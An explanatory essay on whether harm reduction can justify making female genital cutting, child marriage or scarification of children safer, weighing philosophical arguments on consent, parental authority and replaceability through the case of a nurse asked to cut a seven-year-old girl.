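# Harm Reduction and Customary Practices Performed on Children

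## What is harm reduction, and which customs performed on children are at issue?

Harm reduction is an approach to dangerous behaviour that lowers the damage without requiring people to stop first. Health workers developed it for people who inject drugs, and it has since spread through public health. It becomes contentious when someone other than the person at risk chooses the danger. Doctors, ethicists and governments have proposed making the cutting of girls' genitals safer or milder, arguing that families would not soon give it up, and several of those proposals ended in public outrage. Child marriage and scarification, the deliberate scarring of the skin, raise the same problem.

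### From needle exchange to a general method

During the heroin crisis of the 1970s and 1980s, the Netherlands opened the world's first needle and syringe programme, as van Santen, Coutinho and colleagues (2021) recount in *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs*. Associations of drug users in Amsterdam and Rotterdam pressed for such services, so the demand came largely from the people who would use them.

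Liverpool followed in 1986, amid fears that HIV would spread through shared syringes. According to The Nonviolence Project's *The Mersey Harm Reduction Model* (2023), the reasoning was that nobody could make every drug user on Merseyside stop at once, so safer injecting was the best remaining chance of containing the virus. Two services opened next door to each other. One prescribed clean drugs, and the other taught professionals and the public about drugs and later ran a needle exchange, where people could get sterile syringes without first promising to give up heroin.

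The organisers started quietly, with support from the police and the churches and an agreement to avoid publicity. An interviewee in Huck's *The oral history of the Mersey Model* recalls that they were also thinking of the rest of the city, because people who inject drugs have sex with people who do not, and HIV would spread that way into the wider population. The Liverpool exchange therefore stood to benefit third parties, meaning people who are affected by an act but are neither the person asking for help nor the helper.

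Harm reduction soon spread beyond drugs to teenage pregnancy, smoking and drunk driving. Dea and Weinstock (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, observe that although the approach had gone by that name for thirty years and gained worldwide influence, philosophers and political theorists had paid it surprisingly little attention, so its moral grounds had been examined less than its results.

### Two senses of the term, and a neighbour

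Writers on genital cutting use "harm reduction" in two senses, and much of their disagreement comes from shifting between them. *Medicalized Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Kimani and Shell-Duncan, 2018) distinguishes the two. In the loose sense, the term covers any attempt to make the practice less dangerous, for example through cleaner conditions, a more competent practitioner, or a less extensive cut.

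In the strict sense, harm reduction is the public health strategy that came out of work with drug users. Health workers rank the possible outcomes by risk, from giving up the behaviour, which is the safest, to the most dangerous way of continuing it. They then encourage the safest option that the person, or the person's community, will accept. A health worker following this strategy gives syringes to drug users who won't quit yet, but still thinks it would be better if they quit.

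Kimani and Shell-Duncan also distinguish harm reduction from mere regulation, using an example from colonial Kenya. In 1931 and 1932 two Local Native Councils, elected bodies that reported to British administrators, passed resolutions limiting how severe an excision could be. The councils did not require circumcisers to discourage the forms still allowed. Kimani and Shell-Duncan would call this a *regulatory policy* and reserve "harm reduction" for strategies that include abandonment among the options they encourage.

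The distinction is useful but hard to apply from the outside. A girl cut under a regulatory policy and a girl cut under a harm reduction policy may have the same injury. The policies differ in whether somebody is also working to end the custom, and a government can easily promise that and then not do it. Proponents of milder or medically supervised cutting have often described it as a temporary measure for families not yet ready to stop. Yet Kimani and Shell-Duncan remark that governments have not set up their rules on genital cutting as formal harm reduction programmes aimed at abandonment. If they are right, the historical record is mostly evidence about regulation, and we can't tell from it how a harm reduction programme in the strict sense would have fared.

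### Whose risk, and whose permission

An adult who asks for a clean syringe will use it to inject himself. The risk is self-regarding, meaning that it falls mainly on the person who chooses to take it. He can also give consent, which is a valid authorisation by someone able to decide.

This is more complicated with children. An infant cannot agree to a practice at all, and an older child's agreement, called assent, may fall short of consent. A girl of twelve, for example, may want to be cut because her friends have been, because a celebration and gifts follow, or because she dreads being left out. How far her assent falls short of consent depends on her age, what she understands, and what would happen to her if she said no.

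In ordinary medicine, according to Kimani and Shell-Duncan, the law usually treats young children as having a diminished capacity to decide about treatment and gives parents latitude to decide in the child's best interest. States sometimes step in, for example when parents refuse life-saving treatment on religious grounds. With the customs described below, the adult who would normally speak for the child is often the one who wants the custom performed. When such a parent approaches a nurse, the child is a third party to their discussion.

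### Genital cutting

Genital cutting here means the non-therapeutic cutting of girls' genitals, which laws and UN bodies call female genital mutilation, or FGM. WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025) sorts it into four types:

- **Type I** removes some or all of the clitoral glans, which is the part of the clitoris that shows on the outside, or of the fold of skin around it, or both.
- **Type II** is the partial or total removal of the glans and the inner folds of the vulva, sometimes with the outer folds as well.
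- **Type III**, or infibulation, narrows the vaginal opening with a covering seal formed from the folds of the vulva.
- **Type IV** takes in every other harmful procedure on the female genitals for non-medical purposes, such as pricking, piercing or scraping.

Type IV is a residual class of very different practices, so the types are not neatly ordered by severity. Severity still matters a great deal to the argument over harm reduction, because a proposal to replace one form with another would have no medical point if every form were equally dangerous. WHO finds that no form has health benefits and that all forms raise the risk of complications, with greater risk in the more severe forms. The immediate dangers include haemorrhage, infection and death. Later ones include urinary trouble, painful intercourse, difficult childbirth and psychological illness.

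Girls who undergo cutting usually do so between infancy and the age of fifteen. The decision usually starts with women in the family. In *Women's knowledge and attitudes toward female genital mutilation and associated factors*, a study of 821 women in a rural district of southern Ethiopia, 47% named their mother as the one who had decided, 29% both parents, 12% a grandmother and 6% their father. Another 5.5% said they had decided themselves. These figures rely on the women's memories of childhood and on what their families had told them.

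Fathers have more influence over whether a girl is cut than the Ethiopian numbers suggest. *It's a woman's thing* reports that among the Kassena-Nankana of northern Ghana, mothers begin the process but the father must agree. One woman said a girl could not be cut without his consent. Somali midwives cited in the systematic review *Decision-Making Process in Female Genital Mutilation* said that the mother and grandmother propose the cutting, the father pays for it, and he has the final say if they disagree.

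*Decision-making in the practice of female genital mutilation or cutting in Sudan*, a household survey, compared families that had decided to cut their youngest daughter with families that had decided against it. Fathers had joined the discussion in 65% of the households that decided against cutting and 28% of those that chose it, while maternal grandmothers had joined in 5% and 31%, respectively. Fathers who object may be the ones who speak up, so the survey cannot establish that a father's involvement changes the outcome. It does show that relatives argue over cutting and that many of these arguments end with the girl uncut.

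Mothers may themselves be under pressure. In *A part of my life*, women living in Sweden who had undergone cutting described mothers who gave in to their own mothers, and one said that her grandmother had arranged the cutting without asking her parents. Some said that a mother who was present could make sure the girl underwent a less severe type. This is harm reduction in the loose sense, by a mother who perhaps saw no way to prevent the cutting.

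According to WHO, families have girls cut because they feel pressure to do what others do, fear rejection by the community, and believe that cutting prepares a girl for adulthood and marriage and keeps her chaste before marriage and faithful within it. Some families believe their religion prescribes it, although WHO notes that no religious scripture does. In the Sudan survey, 52% of the households that chose cutting gave custom or culture as a reason, and about a quarter gave chastity. Families that decided against it mostly cited health.

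WHO counts more than 230 million girls and women alive today who have undergone genital cutting in 31 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The true total must be higher, since UNFPA, the UN's agency for reproductive health, knows of reports from 94 countries. Traditional practitioners do most of the cutting, though health workers now do a substantial share. In UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), the heads of six UN bodies estimate that 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026, many of them under five. They also report that the share of girls who undergo it has fallen from one in two to one in three, with half of the gains since 1990 coming in the past decade. UNFPA cautions that the data on this trend come from only about a third of the countries where people practise cutting. Progress also varies by country. UN DESA, the UN's department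 of economic and social affairs, records a marked decline in Burkina Faso, Kenya and Sierra Leone in its Sustainable Development Goals Report for 2026, but in some other countries more than 90% of women have undergone the practice.

### Child marriage

Child marriage is a formal marriage, or an informal union in which a couple live as if married, where at least one partner is under eighteen. UNICEF's *Child marriage is a violation of human rights* puts the number of boys and men who married as children at 115 million. According to UNICEF's *International Day of the Girl 2026* (2026), about 650 million women and girls alive today married as children. One girl in five marries before eighteen, and more than 12 million do so each year. UN DESA finds the highest rates in sub-Saharan Africa, at 31% of young women, and in Southern Asia, at 25%. Child marriage is still declining, and it declined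 twice as fast between 2015 and 2024 as in the decade before.

These children are mostly older than the girls who face cutting. UNFPA estimates that 19% of girls marry before eighteen and 4% before fifteen, so roughly four in five child brides are between fifteen and seventeen. A girl of that age can say what she wants, and some enter informal unions on their own initiative. More often, parents or other relatives arrange the match. The bride's say varies enough that UNICEF and its partners agreed in 2003 to track the share of women who had a direct part in choosing their first husband.

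UNICEF holds that consent to marriage cannot be "free and full" when one party is too immature to make an informed decision about a life partner, so even a willing bride may be unable to consent. Soroptimist International's *Child Marriage* goes further and treats every child marriage as a form of forced marriage. That seems too broad for two seventeen-year-olds who have chosen each other, but it fits a thirteen-year-old girl whose father has picked her husband.

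The reasons families give for child marriage are often about survival. Poverty is the most common, with parents hoping for financial security or one less person to feed. Others cite family honour, custom, or protection. War, epidemics and climate disasters make protection a stronger motive, and UNICEF's *Is an End to Child Marriage Within Reach* (2023) describes families in such conditions seeking "refuge" for their daughters in marriage. But marriage often fails to protect girls. Marrying early tends to lead to early pregnancy, an end to schooling, isolation, and a higher risk of violence at home.

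### Scarification

Scarification means deliberately making lasting scars on the skin. According to SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, it was common in the traditional societies of sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and Australia. The Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford stresses its serious ritual purpose and groups it with tattooing, piercing and plastic surgery, as something people do to their own bodies. That comparison is fair for an adult who seeks the marks, but not for a child whose relatives have decided on them.

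Scarification includes at least two customs, one that marks a person as belonging to a people or a family and one that is a kind of medicine. *Scarification in sub-Saharan Africa*, by Garve, Garve and colleagues, is the main review of the subject and covers both, along with the medical risks of unsterile work. Prime Progress' *Like a mob scars kill* reports that some families in Nigeria scar twins to protect them from future evil. It describes most people who receive customary scars as coerced and some as willing.

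There is no single usual age for marking children, but marks meant to heal or protect can be made very early. *Magnitude and Reasons for Harmful Traditional Practices among Children*, a survey of mothers of under-fives in Axum, northern Ethiopia, reports that eyebrow incision was among the common practices, along with cutting the uvula and extracting milk teeth. Outsiders can misread the scars. The case report *Guboow* describes a child whose scars led hospital staff to suspect ritual abuse, until child protection workers interviewed the family and learned that they came from a traditional Somali treatment for illness. The parents had been trying to cure the child, which changes how one judges them but does not lessen the scarring.

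There appears to be no global estimate of how many children undergo scarification. The passage on harmful practices in UN DESA's latest report includes figures for child marriage and genital mutilation but not for scarification. Any claim that the custom is growing or dying out therefore relies on local studies.

### The request

Suppose a mother tells a nurse that her family has decided to have her seven-year-old daughter cut this year. The grandmother already knows a woman who will do it. The mother fears bleeding and infection, so she asks the nurse to do the cutting instead, or at least to make it less dangerous.

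As in Liverpool in 1986, nobody can end the dangerous practice quickly, and a person with medical training could probably lower the risk. But the man at the needle exchange was asking on his own behalf, while the mother is asking for help with something that she and her relatives will do to someone else. The same is true of a father who wants a safer wedding for his fifteen-year-old daughter or cleaner scars for his infant son. The question is whether someone may help when a parent says that the custom will go ahead regardless and asks them to make it safer.

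## Which reasons for harm reduction fail when the person harmed is a child?

A needle exchange worker can give six reasons for handing a man a syringe. Injecting is his choice, and it is not the worker's place to judge him. He will bear most of the damage himself, and he may choose differently next year if he is still alive. He is probably among the worst-off people in the city, and decades of prohibition have not stopped people from using heroin. Because all six reasons favour giving him the syringe, the worker rarely needs to know how much each would justify alone. A nurse whom a mother has asked to cut her seven-year-old daughter does need to know, because several of the reasons assume that the person asking is also the person at risk.

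### Choice, and who bears the cost

The liberal case for leaving drug users to their own choices goes back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule known as the harm principle. Others may try to persuade a man to stop harming himself, but they may not force him to stop for his own good. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," Mill wrote. He also treated a person's voluntary choice as evidence of his interests, because it suggests that he finds what he has chosen desirable, or at least endurable.

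A mother's choice is much weaker evidence about her daughter's interests than an adult's choice is about her own. If the mother underwent cutting herself, she knows more about it than most of its critics do, and her view deserves some weight for that reason. But she cannot know how her daughter will feel about it at thirty. The daughter will also bear most of the consequences, although a mother who refuses may face gossip or a quarrel with her own mother.

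Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle and held that adults must protect them from their own actions as well as from injury by others. In the same paragraph, he also denied liberty to people in what he called "backward states of society", comparing them to minors. The case for protecting the girl depends on her being seven, not on that claim about societies, and would be the same if her family had lived in Oslo for generations.

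Mill also denied that parents may choose for a child as freely as they choose for themselves. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him. He argued that nobody should be free to do as he likes in acting for someone else "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". His main example was schooling. He wanted the state to make it compulsory and to fine fathers whose children could not read.

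Mill argued in the same chapter that if people may do something at their own risk, others must be free to advise them about it, and he hesitated only where the adviser profits. By this reasoning, the exchange worker is free to help because the drug user is free to inject. The mother's freedom cannot justify the nurse's help in this way, because her freedom in her own concerns does not extend to her daughter's body.

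Critics have long objected that almost everything people do affects somebody else, which would leave Mill's protected sphere nearly empty. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, answers that the distinction between harming oneself and harming others was never the important one. On his version of the principle, the only justification for interfering with someone's liberty is to prevent *non-consensual* harm, wherever it falls. That gives four kinds of case:

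| | The person harmed consents | The person harmed does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm falls on the person who acts** | An adult injects heroin, knowing the risk | A man steps on to a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe |
| **The harm falls on someone else** | A tattooist marks an adult who asked for it | Relatives have a seven-year-old girl cut |

Saunders would protect the conduct in the left-hand column and allow interference with the conduct in the right-hand column. He observes that if minors cannot validly consent, harm to them is always non-consensual. He adds that competence comes in degrees. A fourteen-year-old may be competent to decide what to eat but perhaps not whether to have sex, and the greater the risk, the better the evidence of consent should be. A fixed line at eighteen is therefore too simple, but a seven-year-old is well below any plausible age for consenting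 to a permanent injury.

The contrast with the drug user is imperfect, because addiction may leave his consent less than free. Saunders's principle also concerns only which reasons can justify interference, so a person who accepts it may still think a particular ban would do more harm than good.

Stoljar (2020) gives a different version of the appeal to choice in *Disgust or Dignity?*, arguing that a moral duty to protect autonomy and dignity justifies programmes such as supervised injection sites, whatever their effect on total harm. If she is right, the nurse has a similar duty to the girl, whose autonomy is still developing, and that duty is a reason to refuse the mother's request.

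### Refusing to judge

In *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, the philosopher Daniel Weinstock (2020) describes the refusal to judge as one of the features that set harm reduction apart. He says people who take this approach do not think drug use reflects badly on anyone's character, and they do not make quitting the goal. They think the harm comes from doing something risky without regulation, as it might with skateboarding. Kimani and Shell-Duncan use a strict definition that differs from this, in which workers always encourage abandonment as the safest option. Anyone who tries to persuade families to give up genital cutting, even while making it safer, has already judged the practice.

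Weinstock gives two justifications for regulating a troubling practice instead of allowing it freely or banning it. One is that reasonable people disagree about the practice. Defenders of sex work, for example, appeal to autonomy and consent, while opponents appeal to dignity and deny that bodies are commodities. A ban would fail to respect the equal standing of those who think the practice acceptable. Citizens can instead agree to "change the subject" from who is right to which rules would do the least damage.

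The other justification, unenforceability, applies when a government believes a practice is wrong and would like to ban it, but the ban would fail, cost too much, or require intolerable surveillance. For genital cutting, Weinstock gives the example of the worry that families would go somewhere the practice is legal. That worry led some observers to defend the "Seattle compromise", a hospital's plan to offer a ritual nick.

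Both justifications can hold at once, and people can support the same policy for different reasons. Weinstock nevertheless prefers the justification based on reasonable disagreement. A government that regulates a practice only because it cannot enforce a ban still condemns the people involved, and it may bring the ban back when circumstances change. It is also likely to leave the decision to experts who calculate harms. Citizens who recognise that their disagreement is reasonable share no common scale for harms, so they have to deliberate about which ones matter. They can do this while respecting one another and the people who engage in the practice.

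Respect among adults cannot settle what happens to a child. Two citizens who disagree about sex work can each live by their own view, but a disagreement about genital cutting is about what adults may do to a seven-year-old who has no part in their deliberation. If they set the disagreement aside out of mutual respect, she is the one harmed.

Part of the non-judgmental attitude still makes sense, because one can judge a practice without condemning the people who follow it. The nurse can believe that cutting wrongs the girl without thinking that the mother is cruel, and a mother who expects contempt may not come to the nurse.

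### Rotten compromises

Weinstock himself does not extend harm reduction to genital cutting. He borrows from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit the idea of a *rotten compromise*, which people have a duty to refuse even when accepting it would reduce harm. Changing the subject is also a compromise, since each side gives some weight to values it rejects. Weinstock argues that, for certain practices, even this much acceptance would deny the equality and mutual respect that a decent society needs. Because criminal law also expresses a society's deepest commitments, the society might then keep a prohibition that works badly. He thinks legislators should use this reason sparingly.

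Someone who relies on unenforceability alone cannot set such a limit, because the only remaining question is which policy does the least harm. Weinstock thinks his own theory has the advantage of distinguishing reasonable disputes from female genital mutilation. But he classifies genital mutilation as outside reasonable dispute in a single sentence, with almost no argument.

Margalit's (2009) theory in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* does not supply the argument either. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. His examples are the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the acceptance of slavery in the United States Constitution. He considers very few political compromises rotten and does not think that merely shabby ones are always wrong.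 An arrangement between a nurse and a family bears little resemblance to the Munich Agreement. Someone who sees genital cutting as a system for controlling women might call it a regime of cruelty and humiliation, but many of the mothers and grandmothers who maintain it intend neither.

*Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) describes Czechoslovakia as the "victim of the agreement, not party to it", because Britain and France compromised at its expense at Munich. A nurse and a mother who settle on a smaller cut likewise compromise at the girl's expense. Margalit also holds a society accountable according to its "live options", the alternatives that a significant number of its members or their neighbours take up. He blames Jefferson for accepting slavery because abolition was a live option at the time. In the Sudanese household survey, many families had argued about cutting and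 decided against it, so leaving a daughter uncut was a live option for them.

The girl's lack of consent could fill the gap in Weinstock's argument, but relying on it may commit him to more than he wants. Baby boys can't consent to circumcision either, yet many people regard circumcising healthy boys as a matter of reasonable disagreement. Anyone who draws the line at consent has to object to that too. If the line is severity instead, they have to consider whether a ritual nick might be acceptable.

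### The chance to choose differently

One reason for harm reduction is that it gives people time to change their behavior. A man who avoids HIV this year by using clean syringes may give up heroin next year. This reason still applies to the cutting of girls, but less strongly, because a girl cannot later decide to be uncut. Safer cutting mostly gives time to her family, who may decide differently about her younger sister. The girl also benefits, since she has more options later if she avoids infection or a more extensive injury.

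The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of what adults owe children regarding their later choices. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) sets out his theory and then criticises it. Feinberg distinguished rights that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted, from rights that only autonomous adults can exercise, such as free choice of religion. Other people can violate the adult rights before a child is able to exercise them. In Feinberg's example, someone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old baby would already violate his future right to walk down the street, even though the baby cannot yet walk. Feinberg called the adult rights that are held for a child in this way "rights-in-trust", and he called the whole set the child's *right to an open future*.

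Millum thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs persuades people for the wrong reason. The amputation violates the baby's bodily integrity now, and would do so even if nobody expected him to walk. It also destroys a capacity, which is different from closing off one option among many.

He also objects to inferring present duties from a child's future autonomy. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not yet made any decisions for others to respect, so his future autonomy cannot by itself make it wrong for them to decide for him.

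Millum finds a modest right to a reasonable range of options more plausible, but Feinberg's reasoning does not show which options belong in the range. A decade later, in *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that no distinctive right of this kind exists. He argues that the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

This criticism simplifies the argument in the girl's case. The nurse does not need a theory about the adult her patient will become, because the girl already has a right to bodily integrity at seven. The permanence of the injury makes the violation worse, but the injury would violate that right even if she healed completely.

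### A higher threshold without consent

In *Medically Unnecessary Genital Cutting and the Rights of the Child*, the Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity (2019) proposes a demanding test for when parents' reasons can override that right. The group accepts that an adult may choose genital surgery for her appearance or her faith, but it requires medical necessity for someone who cannot consent. Surgery is medically necessary when the state of the person's body poses a serious and urgent threat to her well-being, and intervening without delay is the least harmful feasible way to remove that threat.

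An expected medical benefit is not enough reason to operate on a child. Whether an operation is worth its risks depends partly on how much the patient values that part of her body and how she feels about risk, and nobody knows this about a small child. The group thinks doctors should wait until she can decide, unless there is an emergency.

The test concerns threats that come from the state of the girl's body. A nurse might argue that a small, clean cut passes it, because the girl faces an urgent threat from the woman her grandmother has found and the nurse's cut may be the least harmful way to avert it. But nothing is wrong with the girl's body, and the danger comes from her relatives. Bleeding is just as dangerous whatever its cause, but one reason the source of the threat matters is that relatives, unlike a disease, can change their minds.

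The Brussels group also distinguishes harming a child from wronging her. A doctor who touched an unconscious child's genitals without a medical reason would wrong her even if she suffered no injury and never found out. If that is right, a prick that heals in a day also wrongs a girl, and a nurse can make cutting safer without making it acceptable. The group agrees that a more harmful cut is worse than a less harmful one, other things being equal. They accept that a child's right to bodily integrity may not be absolute. They also doubt that criminal penalties are the right way to protect it, because authorities tend to apply them selectively to already marginalised groups.

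In a later paper, *Genital Modifications in Prepubescent Minors* (2024), the group reports a near-universal ethical consensus in the Global North against medically unnecessary, nonvoluntary genital procedures by clinicians on girls who are not intersex. The group bases its position on the professional duties of licensed clinicians and leaves aside what people do outside healthcare. Its argument therefore applies to the nurse but not to the mother, who has a parent's duties and authority rather than professional duties.

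### What parents may decide

Parents often make lasting choices for their children, such as which language they grow up speaking, where they live and whether they go to church. Refusing to decide would not leave a child free to choose for herself. Millum points out that most people would criticise parents who made no effort to shape their child's moral character.

He gives two examples of choices that close off a child's options without wronging anyone. Graeme declines to have his baby daughter baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants, so she can never join it. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. If children had a right to as many future options as possible, both parents would be violating it, which is hard to believe.

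A defender of the mother can also argue that an uncut girl may face ridicule or have trouble finding a husband, so the mother may not be choosing between harm and safety, and that people who live in the community know more about those dangers than a foreign ethicist does. Western countries also let parents alter children's bodies for customary reasons. The Brussels group discusses a Detroit prosecution of members of the Dawoodi Bohra, a Shia Muslim community. The community's typical form of cutting for girls is less invasive than its circumcision of boys, yet federal law prohibited only the cutting of girls.

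*"FGM" vs. female "cosmetic" surgeries* extends the complaint to operations on intersex infants and to labiaplasty, which surgeons in Western countries have performed on thousands of minors in the past decade. It argues that if lawmakers want to protect children who cannot consent to irreversible changes, they should presumably protect them from all non-medical surgery.

The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it does not help the mother much. A state can become consistent by protecting more children, as the Brussels group would prefer, or by permitting minor cutting of girls. The choice depends on what parental authority is for. Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, argues that parents must exercise their rights so that the child benefits from their having them, and that they have significantly fewer rights than most people suppose. Townsend (2021), in *Defending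 an inclusive right to genital and bodily integrity for children*, gives priority to a child's bodily integrity when it conflicts with the rights of groups.

Both writers start from liberal premises, which a family that thinks of a person mainly as a member of a lineage may reject. But such a family will usually also claim that cutting is good for the girl, so the dispute is then about her interests. On health, WHO finds no benefits and several serious risks. The social benefits are real in some places, but they depend on other families keeping up the custom, and an uncut girl would have much less to fear if her neighbours stopped.

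Cutting a child also differs from raising her. A woman can leave the church of her childhood, though it may have marked her in other ways, but she cannot get back tissue that someone removed when she was seven. Parental authority entitles the mother to a hearing and a large say in her daughter's upbringing, but it does not replace the consent that the drug user could give for himself.

### Care for the worst off

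King (2020), in *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer*, argues that harm reduction was never really about achieving the best total balance of benefit over harm, although most definitions present it as utilitarian. He points out that seat belts and speed limits also reduce harm, yet hardly anyone calls them harm reduction. The term refers to programmes for people who are stigmatised or generally badly off. King suspects that many of these programmes would do poorly if officials compared them with other uses of the same money.

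Supporters also count harms selectively. They include the overdose deaths that a supervised injection site prevents, but not the continuing addiction or the money that surviving customers pay to violent dealers. King still thinks these programmes are right because they give priority to the worst off and do not ask whether people deserve help. He observes that nobody demands a cost-benefit analysis before rescuing a teenage football team trapped in a cave.

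This is incomplete as history, since the Liverpool organisers also wanted to protect the rest of the city from HIV. But the moral argument applies even more strongly to the girl than to the drug user, because she stands to suffer most and nobody could claim she brought it on herself. A nurse who puts the worst off first has to begin with the girl's needs, however much she sympathises with the mother.

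This leaves open what the nurse should do. If the girl is certain to be cut, taking the traditional cutter's place might be the best thing the nurse can do for her. But her younger sisters and the neighbours' daughters are also at risk, and they may be worse off if a nurse makes the custom look respectable.

King's point about selective counting applies here. A clean clinic can reduce bleeding and infection, but a nurse who counts only these harms leaves out the healthy tissue the girl loses and the wrong of cutting her without consent. The complaint about "mixed messages" also becomes harder to dismiss. Supporters of needle exchanges usually reject it because they do not think drug use is bad in itself, and King agrees with them. Yet he thinks most people would see a harmful mixed message in a special emergency team for drunk drivers. Adults who have a girl cut are like drunk drivers in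 that they endanger someone else.

### Whether prohibition is futile

The claim that a ban will fail is a factual one, and it can be true whether the victim is an adult or a child. If families will cut their daughters even when it is illegal, a ban may lead to what Weinstock considers the worst outcome, in which the practice continues without any regulation. But the failure of the war on drugs is poor evidence about genital cutting, because addiction can keep someone injecting for years, while a family makes a new decision for each daughter. Cutting has become less common, so many families do stop, though the decline alone does not show whether laws contributed to it.

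It is just as uncertain whether medical involvement would help end the custom. *Exploring support for medicalized female genital mutilation/cutting*, a study of migrant women in Italy, cites a review by Shell-Duncan and colleagues that found no evidence that medical involvement either ends or perpetuates the practice.

Weinstock also calls a ban unenforceable when the burdens of enforcing it are too great, and some of those burdens change when the victim is a child. To stop casual drug use, the state would have to watch what adults do to themselves in private, which he thinks would grossly violate their privacy. Privacy is a much weaker defence for an adult who injures a child at home. But examining girls' bodies to enforce a ban would create a new problem, because the Brussels group regards any medically unnecessary touching of a child's genitals as a wrong.

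When the person harmed is a child, the case for harm reduction also depends more on the claim that bans are futile. A liberal might oppose a ban on heroin out of respect for the drug user's choice, even if the ban could succeed without excessive harm or expense. There would be little reason to oppose a ban on genital cutting that met the same conditions.

### Does harm reduction apply to children at all?

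*Medicalization of female genital cutting in Malaysia* argues that most harm reduction strategies involve reversible measures and people who can give informed consent, whereas genital cutting is permanent and children cannot consent to it.

A child's lack of consent to a customary practice does not rule out harm reduction. Most programmes serve consenting adults because harm reduction developed around adult drug use. A person's consent matters when she wants to do something risky to her own body, but others do not need it to protect her from harm. A nurse should treat a girl who arrives at a clinic bleeding after a cutting, even though the girl never agreed to be cut. Since the girl bears the injury, she has the most to gain from anything that makes it less severe.

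Accepted harm reduction programmes already protect people who did not choose the risk. The Liverpool needle exchange stood to benefit drug users' sexual partners, some of whom presumably did not know they were in danger. Weinstock notes that harm reduction has also spread to domestic violence, citing work with women who do not leave violent partners.

However, these precedents do not go far enough to justify what the mother wants the nurse to do. A needle exchange protects a drug user's girlfriend by giving him a clean syringe, and a social worker tries to keep a woman safe while she lives with a violent husband. Neither the exchange's staff nor the social worker injures the person they are trying to protect. A nurse who performed the cutting would herself injure the girl to spare her a worse injury from someone else. To justify that, she would have to rely on the mother's claim that the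 family will have the girl cut anyway.

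## Can "they will do it anyway" justify helping?

The mother has made a prediction about her relatives, and a prediction alone cannot tell the nurse what she may do. The usual way of getting from "someone will cut the girl anyway" to "the nurse may cut her" is the *replaceability argument*, which holds that helping is permissible because the act would happen without the helper. For the nurse, it has four premises and a conclusion:

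1. If the nurse refuses, someone else will cut the girl.
2. That person will do the girl more harm than the nurse would.
3. Nobody else will be worse off because the nurse agreed.
4. A person may do something to someone else if it leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been and leaves nobody worse off.
5. Therefore, the nurse may cut the girl.

The first three premises are factual, and the nurse could be wrong about any of them. The fourth is a moral principle, so someone could accept the first three and still reject it.

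### An argument from career choice

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends this kind of reasoning for graduates who want to do good. His example is Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie adds only one. He reasons the same way about harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. Someone else would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks even the people worst affected by climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

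He does not extend this to every job. He distinguishes "morally controversial" careers, such as oil and arms, from "reprehensible" ones, such as contract killing and child trafficking, and he declines to defend earning money for charity through reprehensible work. His practical reasons are that a morally sensitive person probably could not bring herself to do such work, and that she would lose influence over others if she did. He also thinks there are strong reasons against it that do not depend on consequences.

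Cutting a healthy child seems closer to the reprehensible group, because the injury is the job itself. MacAskill offers another defence, for harm that someone foresees but does not intend. His example is a trader whose speculation hurts poor people but who would gladly earn the money some other way. The nurse cannot use this defence, because a nurse who cuts a girl intends the injury.

MacAskill's best historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, so he was working against the Nazis he appeared to serve. A nurse who performs the cutting competently reduces the bleeding, but unlike Schindler, she gives the relatives what they wanted.

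### The break-even point for one girl

Premise 1 treats the cutting as certain. In practice, it is more or less likely, and the nurse's answer may change how likely it is. If we count only the expected harm to this girl, helping is better than refusing when:

chance of cutting with help × harm with help < chance of cutting without help × harm without help

Suppose the girl has a 70% chance of being cut if the nurse refuses and a 95% chance if the nurse agrees. Dividing 0.70 by 0.95 gives about 0.74, so the nurse must make the cutting about 26% less harmful to keep the expected harm the same as if she had refused.

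There are good reasons to expect a nurse's help to raise the chance that a child is cut. If the nurse refuses, the family needs time to get around the refusal, and in that time a father may object or a mother may lose her nerve. A nurse who makes cutting safer also eases the health worries that led many of the Sudanese families to decide against it.

The harm may also be harder to reduce than it looks, because hygiene doesn't prevent the loss of tissue or the lack of consent. Suppose these make up half of the total harm and medical harm makes up the other half. A nurse who halves the medical harm leaves 75% of the total. The expected harm with her help is then 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.70 if she refuses, so helping is slightly worse. To break even, she would have to reduce the medical harm by about 53%. If the loss of tissue and lack of consent made up more than about 74% of the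 total harm, helping would be worse than refusing even if the cutting caused no medical complications.

Different assumptions favour helping. If the local cutter is so dangerous that medical harm makes up 80% of the total, halving the medical harm brings the expected harm with help down to 0.57, well below 0.70. And if the girl is certain to be cut whatever the nurse decides, any reduction in harm counts in favour of helping. A doctor who has watched girls bleed to death and an ethicist who thinks mainly about bodily integrity may therefore disagree mainly because they estimate the medical share differently.

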